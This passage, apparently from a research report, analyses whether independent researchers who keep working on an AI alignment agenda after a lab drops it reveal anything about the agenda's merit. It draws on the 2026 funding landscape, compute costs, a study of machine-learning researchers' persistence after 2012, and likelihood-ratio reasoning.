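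Outsiders also often give up less pay than it seems. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) puts the pay gap between academic and industrial scientists at 28%, but at only 13% after adjusting for personal characteristics and for who chooses which career. The more time academics spend on research rather than development, the less they could expect to earn in industry. Comparing a theorist's grant with the median salary at OpenAI therefore probably exaggerates the pay the theorist gave up, since OpenAI might never have made an offer.

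A better test, based on Stern's method, is to ask stayers which job offers they turned down and look for one that paid more and allowed as much freedom but was on a different alignment topic. Someone who refused such an offer must have wanted to work on their particular agenda, since the other job allowed as much freedom. The same test applies to people who continue without an employer, as Abram Demski did after MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024. The test still can't distinguish belief in an agenda from interest in its problems, and a sincere belief may be wrong.

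### Telling hobbyists from convinced researchers

The most useful evidence is a condition for quitting that the researcher stated before the results came in. A good condition specifies an observable result, a date and what the researcher will do. For example, a researcher might promise to change topic if a method for detecting deception still does no better than a simple classifier by the end of next year. A hobbyist has no reason to make such a promise, and an observer can later check whether the researcher kept it.

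Setting a date to re-evaluate is not enough on its own. The former MIRI contractor resolved to stop and re-evaluate at the end of September, had not settled the question by then, and carried on for two more months without setting another deadline. The contractor later concluded that a person must at least be able to imagine giving up, because otherwise they can only accept a view or investigate it forever. The contractor made progress only with an experiment whose result would bear on whether to do MIRI's kind of research at all.

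Byrnes invites readers to argue that he should spend his time differently, and would count a proof that his problem has no solution as progress. Both suggest an open mind, though he doesn't commit to quitting in either case.

Byrnes finds neuroscience much easier and more satisfying than applying it to alignment, but in 2025 he turned mainly to alignment because he thought it mattered more. He compares that work to wading through waist-deep mud. His account suggests that he puts importance above enjoyment. It does not show that he would leave his agenda if it failed, because he changed tasks without changing agendas.

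An observer can also ask stayers to explain why the lab left and where they disagree, which helps show whether they considered the negative results before deciding to stay. A second question is what they would advise a new student with no stake in the agenda, or how they would spend somebody else's grant. A hobbyist may enjoy the work and still say that nobody should fund it. The second question is just as useful for people who have left, since some, like rmoehn, still think that others should continue.

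## Money and computing power as limits on who can continue

Researchers who believe in a dropped agenda still need someone to pay for their work. Donors are giving far more to AI safety than they did a year ago. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest last updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders that expected to give about $1.85 billion in total in 2026, with some double counting. But about nine tenths of that comes from five organisations that mostly choose their grantees themselves. The largest, Coefficient Giving, accounts for $1 billion. Its open calls in the autumn were for training programmes, events and founders of new organisations, and in September it handed its grants for individuals' career development to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. The OpenAI Foundation, the second largest, had no application route. Someone working alone on an unfashionable theory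 therefore has to seek money mainly from the funders that provide the remaining tenth.

### Small grants after the Long-Term Future Fund

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the obvious place to apply for funding. It began in 2017 as a project of a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it historically gave about $6 million a year, in 100 to 200 grants of $5,000 to $200,000. Its managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it, but much of its funding had probably stopped at least a year earlier. Manifund counts only 20 grants in 2025, worth $1.2 million, though that count may be too low because the fund had posted no grant updates since early 2024.

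One of the managers gave the reasons for the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and none of them concerned the results of the research. Many other funders had arrived since 2017, and the managers had other work that seemed more useful. Full-time grantmaking also left people too little contact with research to recognise promising but unpopular ideas. Some grants, including the grants to individuals that independent researchers depend on, created legal risk for the Centre, and the manager had begun to avoid them. If a lab had stopped an agenda for reasons like these, it would count as an opportunity-driven drop.

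The Centre has replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and about $0.9 million of the old fund's balance. Anyone can apply at any time, without an introduction. Manifund expects the new fund to give $4 million in 2026, less than the LTFF gave in a normal year.

The managers set aside the other roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that one of them, Oliver Habryka, launched in July. Individuals can apply without a charity's backing. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and donors decide which evaluators to follow. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. By November the platform's estimate was about $45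 million, though it had published no list of grantees.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which uses an earlier version of the same process, is harder for individuals to get money from. They need a fiscal sponsor (a charity that agrees to receive the money for them), and a funding round takes six to eight months. SFF also makes faster "Speculation Grants", which usually arrive within a month of approval. Manifund's own grants are smaller and can arrive within days. In 2025 it made 144 of them, totaling $6 million.

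Academics can apply for larger sums, but several of the main programmes are closed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funded 60 projects in its first round. AISI promised in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* to open applications for another round in the summer. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants. The foundation Schmidt Sciences stopped taking applications for its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* in May.

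The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds unconventional science, still supports individuals but has changed what it pays for. Its *Secure AI Grant* offered $10,000 to more than $300,000 for topics such as security and cooperation between AI systems. Grants under its newer call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, are usually smaller, and the topics include locally owned computing hardware, insurance and nanotechnology. Most interpretability projects would be hard to fit into the new call. Foresight also strongly prefers people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

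| Funder | Size of grant | Terms | Open in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Mostly below $150,000 | Individuals and new projects | Yes |
| Manifund | About $42,000 on average in 2025 | Can decide within days | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Not yet published | Individuals can apply | Yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $390,000 on average in 2025, mostly to organisations | Fiscal sponsor needed; six to eight months | Yes, for the next round |
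| Foresight Institute | $30,000 to $100,000 | About three months' review | Closed 31 October |
| Schmidt Sciences | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above | Projects of one to three years | Closed 17 May |
| AISI | £50,000 to £1 million | Computing and expert support available | Closed |

Published acceptance rates are low. AISI received more than 800 applications for its 60 grants and shortlisted 101, so at most 7.5% succeeded. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for work on AI systems that accept correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports a similar rate for a general small-grants programme, with 42 awards from 654 applications.

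The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) normally evaluates an application only if it has received a Speculation Grant. SFF reports that more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. This is not an acceptance rate, and it doesn't show how many applicants SFF turned away earlier. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, an SFF evaluator mentions more than 200 applications that got past this stage in 2026. SFF recommended 115 grants, so at most a little over half of those applications succeeded.

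How long such sums last depends on the recipient's living costs. *AIAF Fellowship 2026*, an advertisement for eight weeks of paid alignment research, offered computing plus $12,000, equivalent to $78,000 a year. At $80,000 a year, an average Manifund grant pays one person for about six months, and an average grant from the Corrigibility Research Fund pays for ten or eleven weeks. Many independent researchers therefore have to look for another grant soon after receiving one.

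### Leaving because the money ends

A count of researchers who stayed does not distinguish those who left because a grant ended from those who lost faith in the agenda. *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023), a report on the LTFF's grants, gives a clear example of money deciding who could work. The fund did not know how much donors would give, so it put on hold the lowest-ranked grants, about 40% of those it had judged good enough to make. Merit therefore played some part, but applicants just above and just below the cut must have been very similar. Comparing what they did next would help show how many people leave only for lack of money.

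A funder can also change its plans while applicants wait. Coefficient Giving invited proposals on using AI for forecasting, then announced in February 2026 that it was closing its Forecasting Fund. It promised in its *Request for Proposals* to finish evaluating the applications but expected to fund fewer than it had announced. An applicant could therefore miss out on a grant even if no one found fault with the project.

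Other reasons for losing funding have even less to do with research. In October 2026, SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, who works on the theory of natural abstractions, citing public statements it found objectionable and contrary to its values. Wentworth had already received an earlier Speculation Grant. If he stopped work because he did not get the rest of the money, that would not be evidence about the merits of his research agenda.

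A slow funding decision can have the same effect as a refusal. Applications for SFF's main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and the recommendations came out on 30 September. A researcher whose previous grant ended in June would have needed savings or a Speculation Grant to get through the summer. Some people find a donor to cover the gap. Joel Becker, who distributes money through Manifund, gave $150,000 in bridge funding to Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney. But researchers unknown to such donors may have to take other jobs.

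An observer should record when each departing researcher's last grant ended and whether they applied for another. Someone who leaves with a year of funding unspent, or turns down a renewal, has probably changed their mind about the agenda or found something better, while someone who leaves a month after a third rejection may still believe in it.

It is better to report the share of researchers who stayed twice, once counting everyone and once leaving out those who ran out of money. In the earlier invented example, 12 of 40 outsiders, or 30%, stayed after a drop. If 15 of the 28 who left had lost their funding, leaving them out would raise the share to 12 of 25, or 48%. The observer would have to treat the comparison agendas in the same way, and even then the higher figure could mislead. Funders sometimes refuse a renewal because the results were bad, so leaving out those researchers also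 removes some of the evidence against the agenda.

### Funders who follow the labs

Researchers outside a lab may still face its incentives if it supplies their funder's money. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI support the Alignment Project, and AISI reports that £5.6 million of the project's £27 million comes from OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Leading AI developers also helped set up the AI Safety Fund, which started with more than $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several projects on cybersecurity and other dangerous capabilities, which are topics of interest to companies about to release a model.

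More money of this kind is on the way. The LTFF manager wrote of billions of dollars in potential donations from AI company employees, and the SFF evaluator expected many new donors to be people selling shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. These donors will know the subject well, but many will have learned which agendas are promising from colleagues at the same few companies. Some funders try to avoid depending on these companies. The Astralis Foundation, for example, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, but it doesn't accept unsolicited applications.

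Researchers who take a lab's money don't necessarily adopt its research priorities. Expert reviewers chose the Alignment Project's grantees, who include economists studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, work that differs from a lab's own research plan.

Funders may also follow labs because they ask the same experts. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for 21 research areas, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Its staff starred their favourite areas and held proposals in three others to a high standard, including conceptual work and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. They encouraged anyone considering more than one area to avoid those three. A theorist who needed a grant and followed this advice would have left an agenda without learning anything new about it.

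Open Philanthropy admitted that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes placements with the foundation's technical team, writing part of a call usually involves reading the literature and asking many outsiders for their opinions. If some of those people work at labs, a lab's change of mind can reach the funder as expert advice. Evaluators are more likely to rely on other people's opinions when they have little time. SFF expects each evaluator to work about 30 hours on a round, or nine minutes for each of 200 applications. The evaluator who reported these figures spends longer but still felt "starved for time".

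But a funder and a lab can agree because both have read the same results, and the order of events helps distinguish the two explanations. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call sought methods beyond sparse autoencoders for finding features inside networks. Applications closed in mid-April 2025, so Open Philanthropy probably wrote the call before Google DeepMind published its negative results in late March. If so, it reached its view on other grounds, unless it had heard about the results privately.

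Funders do not always leave when a sponsor does. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, but the following year the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, $258,000 for Wentworth's research and $202,000 for James Payor's (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). All three work on similar mathematical theory. Two of the round's twelve evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, so the round was not wholly independent of it. SFF does not publish how each evaluator voted. Smaller donors also support unfashionable work. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes one donor's grants, mostly under $50,000 each, to individuals and very small groups working on aligning superintelligence.

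Researchers have fewer independent sources of money than the number of funders suggests. Dustin Moskovitz is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving. He also provided $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and planned to give about $5 million in Lightcone Commons' first round. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in AI companies, provided the rest of the SFF money and offered Lightcone Commons $10 million. FAR.AI, the research group that raised money from several funders, also makes grants to academics and independent researchers. Open Philanthropy supplied the $12 million for these grants, according to *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI's page on the programme. The four programmes have different evaluators, so a researcher rejected by one may still get money from another, but all four would have less to give if Moskovitz lost interest in AI safety.

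### The same budget for theorists and experimenters

Suppose funders consider two agendas equally promising and give each $1 million a year. The first is mathematical and costs $80,000 per researcher, so the money supports twelve people. The second involves experiments on large models and costs $250,000 per researcher, including computing, so it supports only four. Someone who judged the agendas by their number of researchers would think the mathematical one had three times the support.

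The difference in cost can also distort person-level persistence, the share of the original outsiders who stay. Suppose a lab used to give the experimenters free computing, so that they too cost only $80,000 each and both agendas had twelve outsiders. The lab then drops both agendas and stops supplying the computing. All twelve theorists can stay, but only four of the experimenters can. Persistence is 100% for theory and 33% for experiments, although nobody has learned anything about either agenda.

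If the funders later cut each budget to $240,000, the theoretical agenda can still fund three theorists, but the experimental agenda ends because it can't fund even one experimenter. A theorist can also continue on savings or in the evenings, while experiments require someone to pay for the processors. Agendas that need a lot of computing will therefore tend to disappear sooner after labs and funders drop them, even if they are just as good.

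Comparing money as well as people helps correct this. In the first example both agendas receive $1 million, which accurately reflects the funders' opinion of them. An observer can also limit the comparison to agendas whose researchers cost about the same as those on the dropped agenda. That would mean comparing interpretability work on large models with other experimental work, and agent foundations with other theory.

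### Whether AI has made it cheaper to continue alone

Two developments may have made it easier for researchers to continue without the support of a lab or funder. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study or retrain it without paying for the original training. AI research agents can also write code and run experiments that used to take a team of people.

There is little evidence that either has reduced the total cost. In its 2026 call, Foresight favoured projects that rely mainly on AI to make progress, and it wanted applicants to automate their work instead of asking for large team budgets. This shows only one funder's preference, and its grantees will not be typical because it selected them for working this way. Other funders still treat computing as a major expense. AISI offers computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach", and the AIAF fellowship covers processors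 and access to commercial models for each team.

Using agents can also add to a project's costs, because an independent researcher can work unpaid for a while but an agent's provider charges for every hour of use. Running experiments on an open-weight model costs money even if the model itself is free. If a lab dropped a method because it failed on the lab's largest models, an outsider may need a model of similar size to check the result. Funders could learn more about these costs by comparing the budgets of similar projects from year to year, with salaries and computing listed separately.

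Small changes in cost could substantially change how many people can continue each agenda. In the invented example, if an experimenter's pay is $80,000, computing accounts for the other $170,000. Halving the computing cost would allow the same $1 million to support six experimenters instead of four. If each theorist also began spending $20,000 a year on agents, it would support ten theorists instead of twelve. The experimental agenda would appear to be gaining on the theoretical one, although nobody's opinion of either had changed.

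## Machine learning researchers who kept to their methods after 2012

Alignment agendas are too small and too recent to show what usually happens to people who stay with one, but machine learning offers a much larger case. In December 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton presented AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far more accurately than its rivals. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, then displaced the statistical methods on which much of the field had built its careers. Everyone could read the evidence, and established researchers probably did not depend on the next small grant for their living expenses.

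In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) measured how far these researchers moved from their earlier work and how their papers fared afterwards.

### A score for persistence

Bao and colleagues tracked the ICML and NeurIPS papers of 5,359 researchers until 2022. Each researcher had published at least one paper at these two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. Later work did not affect who was included, so the cohort contains people who stopped publishing there after 2012.

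For each researcher and year, software compared the titles and abstracts of that year's papers with those of the person's earlier conference papers. It converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for papers on similar subjects. Most people have more old papers than new ones, which would distort the comparison, so the software drew a random sample of old papers to match the number of new ones. It repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. The persistence score runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for new work that more closely resembles the old. The average was about 41.

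The score combines problem and method, so someone who began using deep learning on a problem they had always studied would get a lower score. A researcher who had worked on neural networks for decades and continued to do so would score high, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone kept to an outdated method.

Bao and colleagues compared persistence with two outcomes: the number of papers a researcher published at the conferences in a year, and the average citation rank of those papers. A rank of 70 means that a paper had more citations than about 70% of the papers at the same conference that year. In simplified form, their model for citation rank is:

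*rank = β₁ × persistence + β₂ × persistence × after + controls + author effect + year effect + error*

The term "after" is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The author effect accounts for anything constant about a person, such as talent, so the model compares each researcher's more persistent years with their less persistent ones. The year effect accounts for whatever affected everyone that year. The model also controls for the researcher's result in the previous year, the number and standing of their co-authors, and how often the researcher had worked with them before. β₂ measures how much the relation between persistence and citation rank changed once deep learning arrived.

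### More papers, lower citation rank

In the full model, persistence had no visible relation to citation rank before 2013 (β₁ is almost exactly zero). From 2013 on, ten more points of persistence was associated with a rank about 1.8 percentiles lower (β₂ is about −0.18, with a standard error of 0.05). This difference is small, and all the variables together account for only about 3% of the variation in rank beyond the author and year effects.

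More persistent researchers also published more after 2013, with about 0.28 more papers a year for every ten points of persistence. When Bao and colleagues multiplied each year's papers by their citation rank, the total also rose with persistence, so whether keeping to their methods benefited researchers depends on the measure used. Part of the link between persistence and output could be an artefact. If the software pools a year's papers before comparing them, years with more papers will tend to score higher on persistence, because averages of several papers differ less than single papers do.

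The citation penalty for keeping to their methods was near zero from 2013 to 2015 and reached −0.28 in 2022, the only single year in which it was clearly different from zero. Someone who checked two years after AlexNet would have concluded that there was no penalty.

Previously successful researchers, especially prolific ones, adapted more slowly. Each extra paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score 3.2 points higher, while a citation rank ten percentiles higher was associated with a score only 0.15 points higher. Researchers in large teams, or with co-authors they had often worked with before, also changed less. These estimates pool all the years since 2003, so they don't isolate how researchers reacted to deep learning. Bao and colleagues note that the reluctance may be rational, since the most prolific researchers have the most output to lose by retraining.

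### Declining topics and missing researchers

The penalty might come from the field losing interest in a topic rather than from a researcher's persistence. Someone who kept working on kernel methods, an older family of statistical techniques, would have lost citations as interest faded, however good the work was. To check this, Bao and colleagues sorted papers into 30 topics and ranked each paper only against others on the same topic from the same year. The penalty shrank by about a fifth, from 0.154 to 0.124. (The starting figure is lower than 0.18 because this check also included papers from ICLR, a deep learning conference founded in 2013.) But 30 topics are few for a whole field, and readers may also have preferred deep learning within each topic. The data can't be used to separate such preferences from differences in quality.

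Two further checks gave weaker results. One compared persistence in a given year with citation rank two years later and found a coefficient of −0.043, with a standard error of 0.077. Plausible values run from about −0.19 to +0.11, which includes both the main estimate and zero. Only a third of the data remained, because a researcher had to publish three years in a row to count. Bao and colleagues therefore call the result uninformative, which is fair. The main finding, that papers unlike their author's earlier work attracted more citations, still rests on papers from a single year at a time. It is still unknown whether moving away from earlier work improved a researcher's later work.

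The other check compared 926 matched pairs of researchers who had looked similar before 2013 but differed in persistence afterwards. The persistent ones published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was about one percentile lower, but chance could easily explain that gap.

About half of the researchers (2,739 of 5,359) enter the full model of citation rank. People who published in only one year have no earlier work for the software to compare, and the others contribute about four years each. Many researchers also left the conferences. The number observed per year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, partly because nobody could join the cohort after 2012. Those who left had mostly published less and received fewer citations. Their persistence before 2013 did not help predict who would leave, but this is only partly reassuring, because someone who kept to an old method after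 2013 and had every paper rejected would have no later score.

Bao and colleagues tested how much the missing people affect the result by adding them back with assumed citation ranks. The penalty grows slightly, to 0.193, if they all keep their own earlier rank, and disappears if they all have a rank of zero. The second assumption is extreme, since the leavers' older papers were still being cited, but the size of the penalty clearly depends on what is assumed about people whose later work nobody observed.

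### The few who kept working on neural networks

Neural networks were an unfashionable method before 2012. Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* says they were already in disrepute when Hinton began graduate work on them in 1972. A 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had given computer scientists the impression that they were nonsense. By the early 2000s, Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were among a small group who remained committed to neural networks, according to the prize announcement in DFKI's *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award*. In Deep Dojo's *Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, Bengio recalls having to twist his students' arms to work on neural networks because they feared that reviewers would reject their papers, which quite often happened.

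Hinton could afford to continue. He told CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, that he came to Canada in 1987 partly because it had offered him a fellowship, which he held while teaching at the University of Toronto. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, reports that Canada's research council for science and engineering also supported him. CIFAR's funding ended in the mid-1990s, but in 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded it to start a programme on neural computation, which Hinton led for ten years. The following year it opened a summer school with 28 participants. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists the programme's first renewal in 2008, four years before AlexNet. CIFAR has an interest in promoting this account, but Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*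 also credits CIFAR's support with letting the three researchers continue and build a community.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio worked on neural networks before AlexNet made them the standard method in machine learning. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

Besides the researchers' own ideas, AlexNet needed ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs released in 2009, and CUDA, a platform that let programmers use Nvidia's graphics chips for other calculations, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Earlier image collections were too small to train such large networks, according to a later article in Communications of the ACM. Hinton credits larger datasets and faster processors with turning neural networks from a curiosity into a practical approach.

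The sceptics of the 1990s may therefore have read the available evidence correctly and still have been wrong about the future. No experiment at the time could have settled which method would win, because the necessary data and chips didn't exist yet. Knowing whether the holdouts or the sceptics better understood the published results would have been little help in predicting the outcome.

### Why the famous holdouts mislead

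Survivorship bias is the distortion of judging only by the cases that passed some filter, which here is success. People remember Hinton's persistence because he turned out to be right, while researchers who spent the same decades on methods that never worked received no prizes and appear in few histories.

Suppose there were 20 unpopular methods, each with five people who refused to give it up, and one method eventually worked. Five of the 100 holdouts were right. Someone who reads only about prizewinners will see only those five and conclude that stubbornness works. A sponsor that supported all 20 methods might still be satisfied, since the one success could be worth more than the 19 failures cost. But the success gives an observer no reason to believe any particular holdout.

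Hinton's advice to young researchers has the same weakness. In *Neural Net Worth* he tells them that if they have good intuitions they should follow them, and if they have bad ones it doesn't matter what they do. But someone with poor intuitions about one method might do useful work on another if they listened to their critics. Researchers also don't know in advance whether their intuitions are good.

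The familiar history of researchers who persisted with neural networks gives much of the credit to three people and may leave out others. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* disputes the claim that the mainstream had largely abandoned convolutional networks, the type used for images, before 2012. It cites a different group, whose networks won a 2011 traffic-sign recognition contest and made half as many mistakes as people did.

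Bao and colleagues avoid selecting only winners, since their cohort includes anyone who published at the conferences before the change. But their results depend on when their data end. A similar study of neural network researchers that ended in 2005 might well have found that persistence led to rejected papers and few citations. Likewise, data that end in 2022 can't rule out the return of an older method. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed later recognition of unconventional work.

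### Staying and leaving in ordinary times

Few fields change as abruptly as machine learning did, and in calmer ones, researchers who keep to their topics often seem to do better. Zeng and colleagues found that physicists who frequently switched topics received fewer citations per paper at every stage of their careers. They also published less during their first 12 years, but more later. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that researchers received about 26% more citations per paper when they were one standard deviation more specialised.

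Such figures don't show that staying with a topic leads to more citations. Yang and colleagues note that other studies found the opposite, and in their own data the apparent harm from frequent switching disappeared once they controlled for past success. Scientists who are already successful switch less and also go on receiving more citations.

Changing fields can set back even people early in their careers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who were changing discipline faced a penalty in doctoral admissions. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptionally influential work. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty. Alignment researchers who switch agendas usually make a much smaller change, but they too may need someone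 on the new agenda to vouch for them.

A leading scientist's death is a cleaner test of what happens to a topic when its main contributor disappears. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. After the deaths, the scientists' former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in these subfields, while everyone else published about 9% more. Much of the increase came from newcomers to the subfield, and the additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. The total number of papers barely changed, so a count of papers alone would have missed this shift in who was publishing.

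A scientist's death is not evidence about whether their research was promising, yet their co-authors published much less on it afterward. Outsiders who worked closely with a lab may also work less on an agenda after the lab drops it, because they have lost a partner. Newcomers may also arrive for reasons unrelated to new evidence. Azoulay and colleagues found that more newcomers entered a field when the dead scientist had been especially eminent, which suggests that a dominant figure had discouraged them. They warn that fields with expensive equipment may behave differently, because insiders who control the equipment are likely to take over. Experiments on large AI models may resemble those fields more than mathematical theory does.

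### Applying this to alignment

The evidence for deep learning after 2012 was public and strong, yet many machine learning researchers continued to write papers much like their earlier ones. Some already worked on neural networks and had no need to change, but others had established teams and a steady output to protect. Alignment researchers outside a lab can have the same reasons to continue an agenda the lab has dropped. In the control-group argument, their staying is a sign that the lab's negative results were probably too weak to make an informed person leave, but it is at best weak evidence of that.

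The citation penalty is harder to generalize to alignment research, because citations measure how other researchers receive a paper, not whether it is right. In image recognition, anyone could check a method's accuracy on the same photographs, but many alignment agendas have no comparable test. If an agenda goes out of fashion after a well-known lab drops it, researchers who continue it may lose citations even if their work is sound.

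The two groups also differ in job security. Members of the cohort had published their first paper, on average, more than a decade before the change, so most probably held salaried posts. Hinton still had a university post after CIFAR's first funding ended. Many independent alignment researchers have only a short grant, so their leaving is weaker evidence of what they believe than a tenured professor's would be.

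Alignment agendas also have too few people for the same regression. If an agenda had 40 outsiders who each contributed four years of data, about the average per researcher in the conference study, there would be 160 observations instead of 11,016. The standard error would rise from 0.05 to roughly 0.43, more than twice the effect that Bao and colleagues found.

The persistence score would still help find researchers in a group that small who had only renamed their work, or who had changed the work but kept the agenda's name. Someone would then have to read the papers, since a researcher may score low just for applying a new method to the same problem.

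## How much persistence shows, and which comparisons would show more

Suppose an observer establishes when a lab dropped an agenda, lists ten researchers outside the lab who were working on it, and finds that seven continued. According to the control-group argument, the lab probably left for reasons of its own. That conclusion depends on the five conditions set out at the start, and violating them can bias it in either direction.

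### What breaks each condition

Outsiders can respond only to evidence they have seen. If the lab dropped an agenda because of the evidence but kept its worst results private, the drop will look like a move to better opportunities. The same thing happens if the lab publishes those results and outsiders ignore them.

In medicine, *Persistence of contradicted claims in the literature* (2007) examined articles that cited famous observational studies after large randomised trials had contradicted them. In 2005, half of the sampled articles citing two studies of vitamin E and heart disease still took a favourable view of the contradicted claim. For the claim that beta-carotene prevents cancer, 62.5% were still favourable about ten years after the trials. Articles that also cited the contradicting trial were much less likely to be favourable, and the favourable articles on beta-carotene did not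 consider the trials at all. Authors who cite a trial may be the ones it had already persuaded, so this doesn't prove that reading it changes minds. But it suggests an easy check on researchers who continue a dropped agenda: whether their later papers cite and answer the lab's negative result. Unpublished results are harder to find, and finding them may require asking people who have left the lab.

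Exposure to the lab's incentives usually causes the opposite error, because outsiders with ties to the lab may drop the agenda when the lab does. Hopes of a job at a rival lab can instead lead outsiders to stay. If outsiders without ties to any lab stay at about the same rate as the rest, incentives probably made little difference.

To a researcher who is unwilling to change their mind, every decision by a lab or funder to drop an agenda looks driven by opportunity. Good signs that a researcher is willing include stating in advance what would make them quit and having given up an earlier method or project because it failed.

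It is easy to underestimate how much the lab's decision affects other researchers. In early 2025, news reports listed words that American federal agencies were using to flag research, such as "women" and "climate crisis". To study how economists responded, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat*, compared papers written mostly at universities that rely heavily on federal research money with other American papers. In the first group, the share of papers using a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by about 2.5 percentage points relative to the other papers. That is a large change, since only about 11% of all the papers in the sample used the words this way.

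Most of these economists had no federal grant to lose. Fewer than a fifth of the American papers acknowledged federal funding, and excluding them barely changed the estimate. So a sponsor can change what people study without paying them. But the statistical evidence is fairly weak. When Rohner and colleagues classified each author by their own university instead of the whole team's, the effect roughly halved and chance could explain it. Political pressure is also more frightening than a lab's change of plan.

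Sponsors can also attract people they don't pay. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) studied 21 calls for proposals from a Swedish foundation, each on a topic it had chosen. Applicants' later papers moved closer to the topic of the call than those of similar scientists who hadn't applied, and rejected applicants moved about as far as winners. Writing a proposal may have given the rejected applicants ideas and collaborators that they kept, or they may have been moving towards the topic anyway. An observer who used them as an unaffected comparison group would have concluded that the foundation's money had no effect on researchers' topics, and might have missed an effect of the call itself.

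When a lab's decision to drop an agenda drives outsiders away too, this spillover makes the drop look evidence-driven. Dates can help reveal it. Departures that begin after the lab publishes bad results but before it announces its decision are probably responses to the results. If the lab publishes both on the same day, the observer has to ask the people who left which one made them leave. Spillover occasionally keeps people on an agenda instead, because a dominant lab's exit leaves them more room.

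Losing funding also makes researchers look as if they dropped an agenda because of the evidence, unless the observer has recorded when each person's funding stopped. The likely sources of error therefore depend on how many outsiders stayed. If most stayed, the main ones are unseen evidence, stubbornness and jobs at other labs, whereas if most left, they are lost funding, spillover and ties to the lab that dropped the agenda. These errors may partly cancel out, but that isn't a safe assumption.

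### How strong the evidence is

A likelihood ratio measures how much likelier an observation is under one explanation than under another. A ratio of 1 means that the observation doesn't help to choose between them. Suppose each outsider stays with probability 0.75 after an opportunity-driven drop and 0.60 after an evidence-driven one, and that each decides independently. If seven of ten stay, the ratio is:

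*(0.75 ÷ 0.60)⁷ × (0.25 ÷ 0.40)³ ≈ 1.2*

Each person who stays multiplies the odds that the lab left for its own reasons by 1.25, and each who leaves multiplies them by 0.625. Seventy per cent of the outsiders stayed, so someone who began with even odds between the two explanations should end up 54% confident that the lab left for its own reasons, an increase of only four percentage points.

If the outsiders were much more willing to quit, and each would stay with probability 0.20 when the evidence was bad enough to make the lab drop the agenda, the same seven stayers would give a ratio of about 320.

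| Chance of staying after an evidence-driven drop | Effect of each stayer | Effect of each leaver | Ratio if seven of ten stay | Confidence, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | × 1.25 | × 0.625 | 1.2 | 54% |
| 0.20 | × 3.75 | × 0.3125 | 320 | 99.7% |

The figure of 0.75 is easier to estimate, because similar agendas that no lab dropped show how many people normally stay. Estimating the second figure requires earlier drops that were known to be evidence-driven, and alignment has very few. The medical citations offer a hint. If outsiders stayed as often as those articles remained favourable, between 50% and 62% of the time, the ratio would be between about 2.1 and 1.1. The true rate of staying could be lower, because an article can repeat an old claim in passing, while a researcher who stays spends another year on it. But without evidence that a particular group is more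 likely to quit than this, it would be unwise to assume 0.20.

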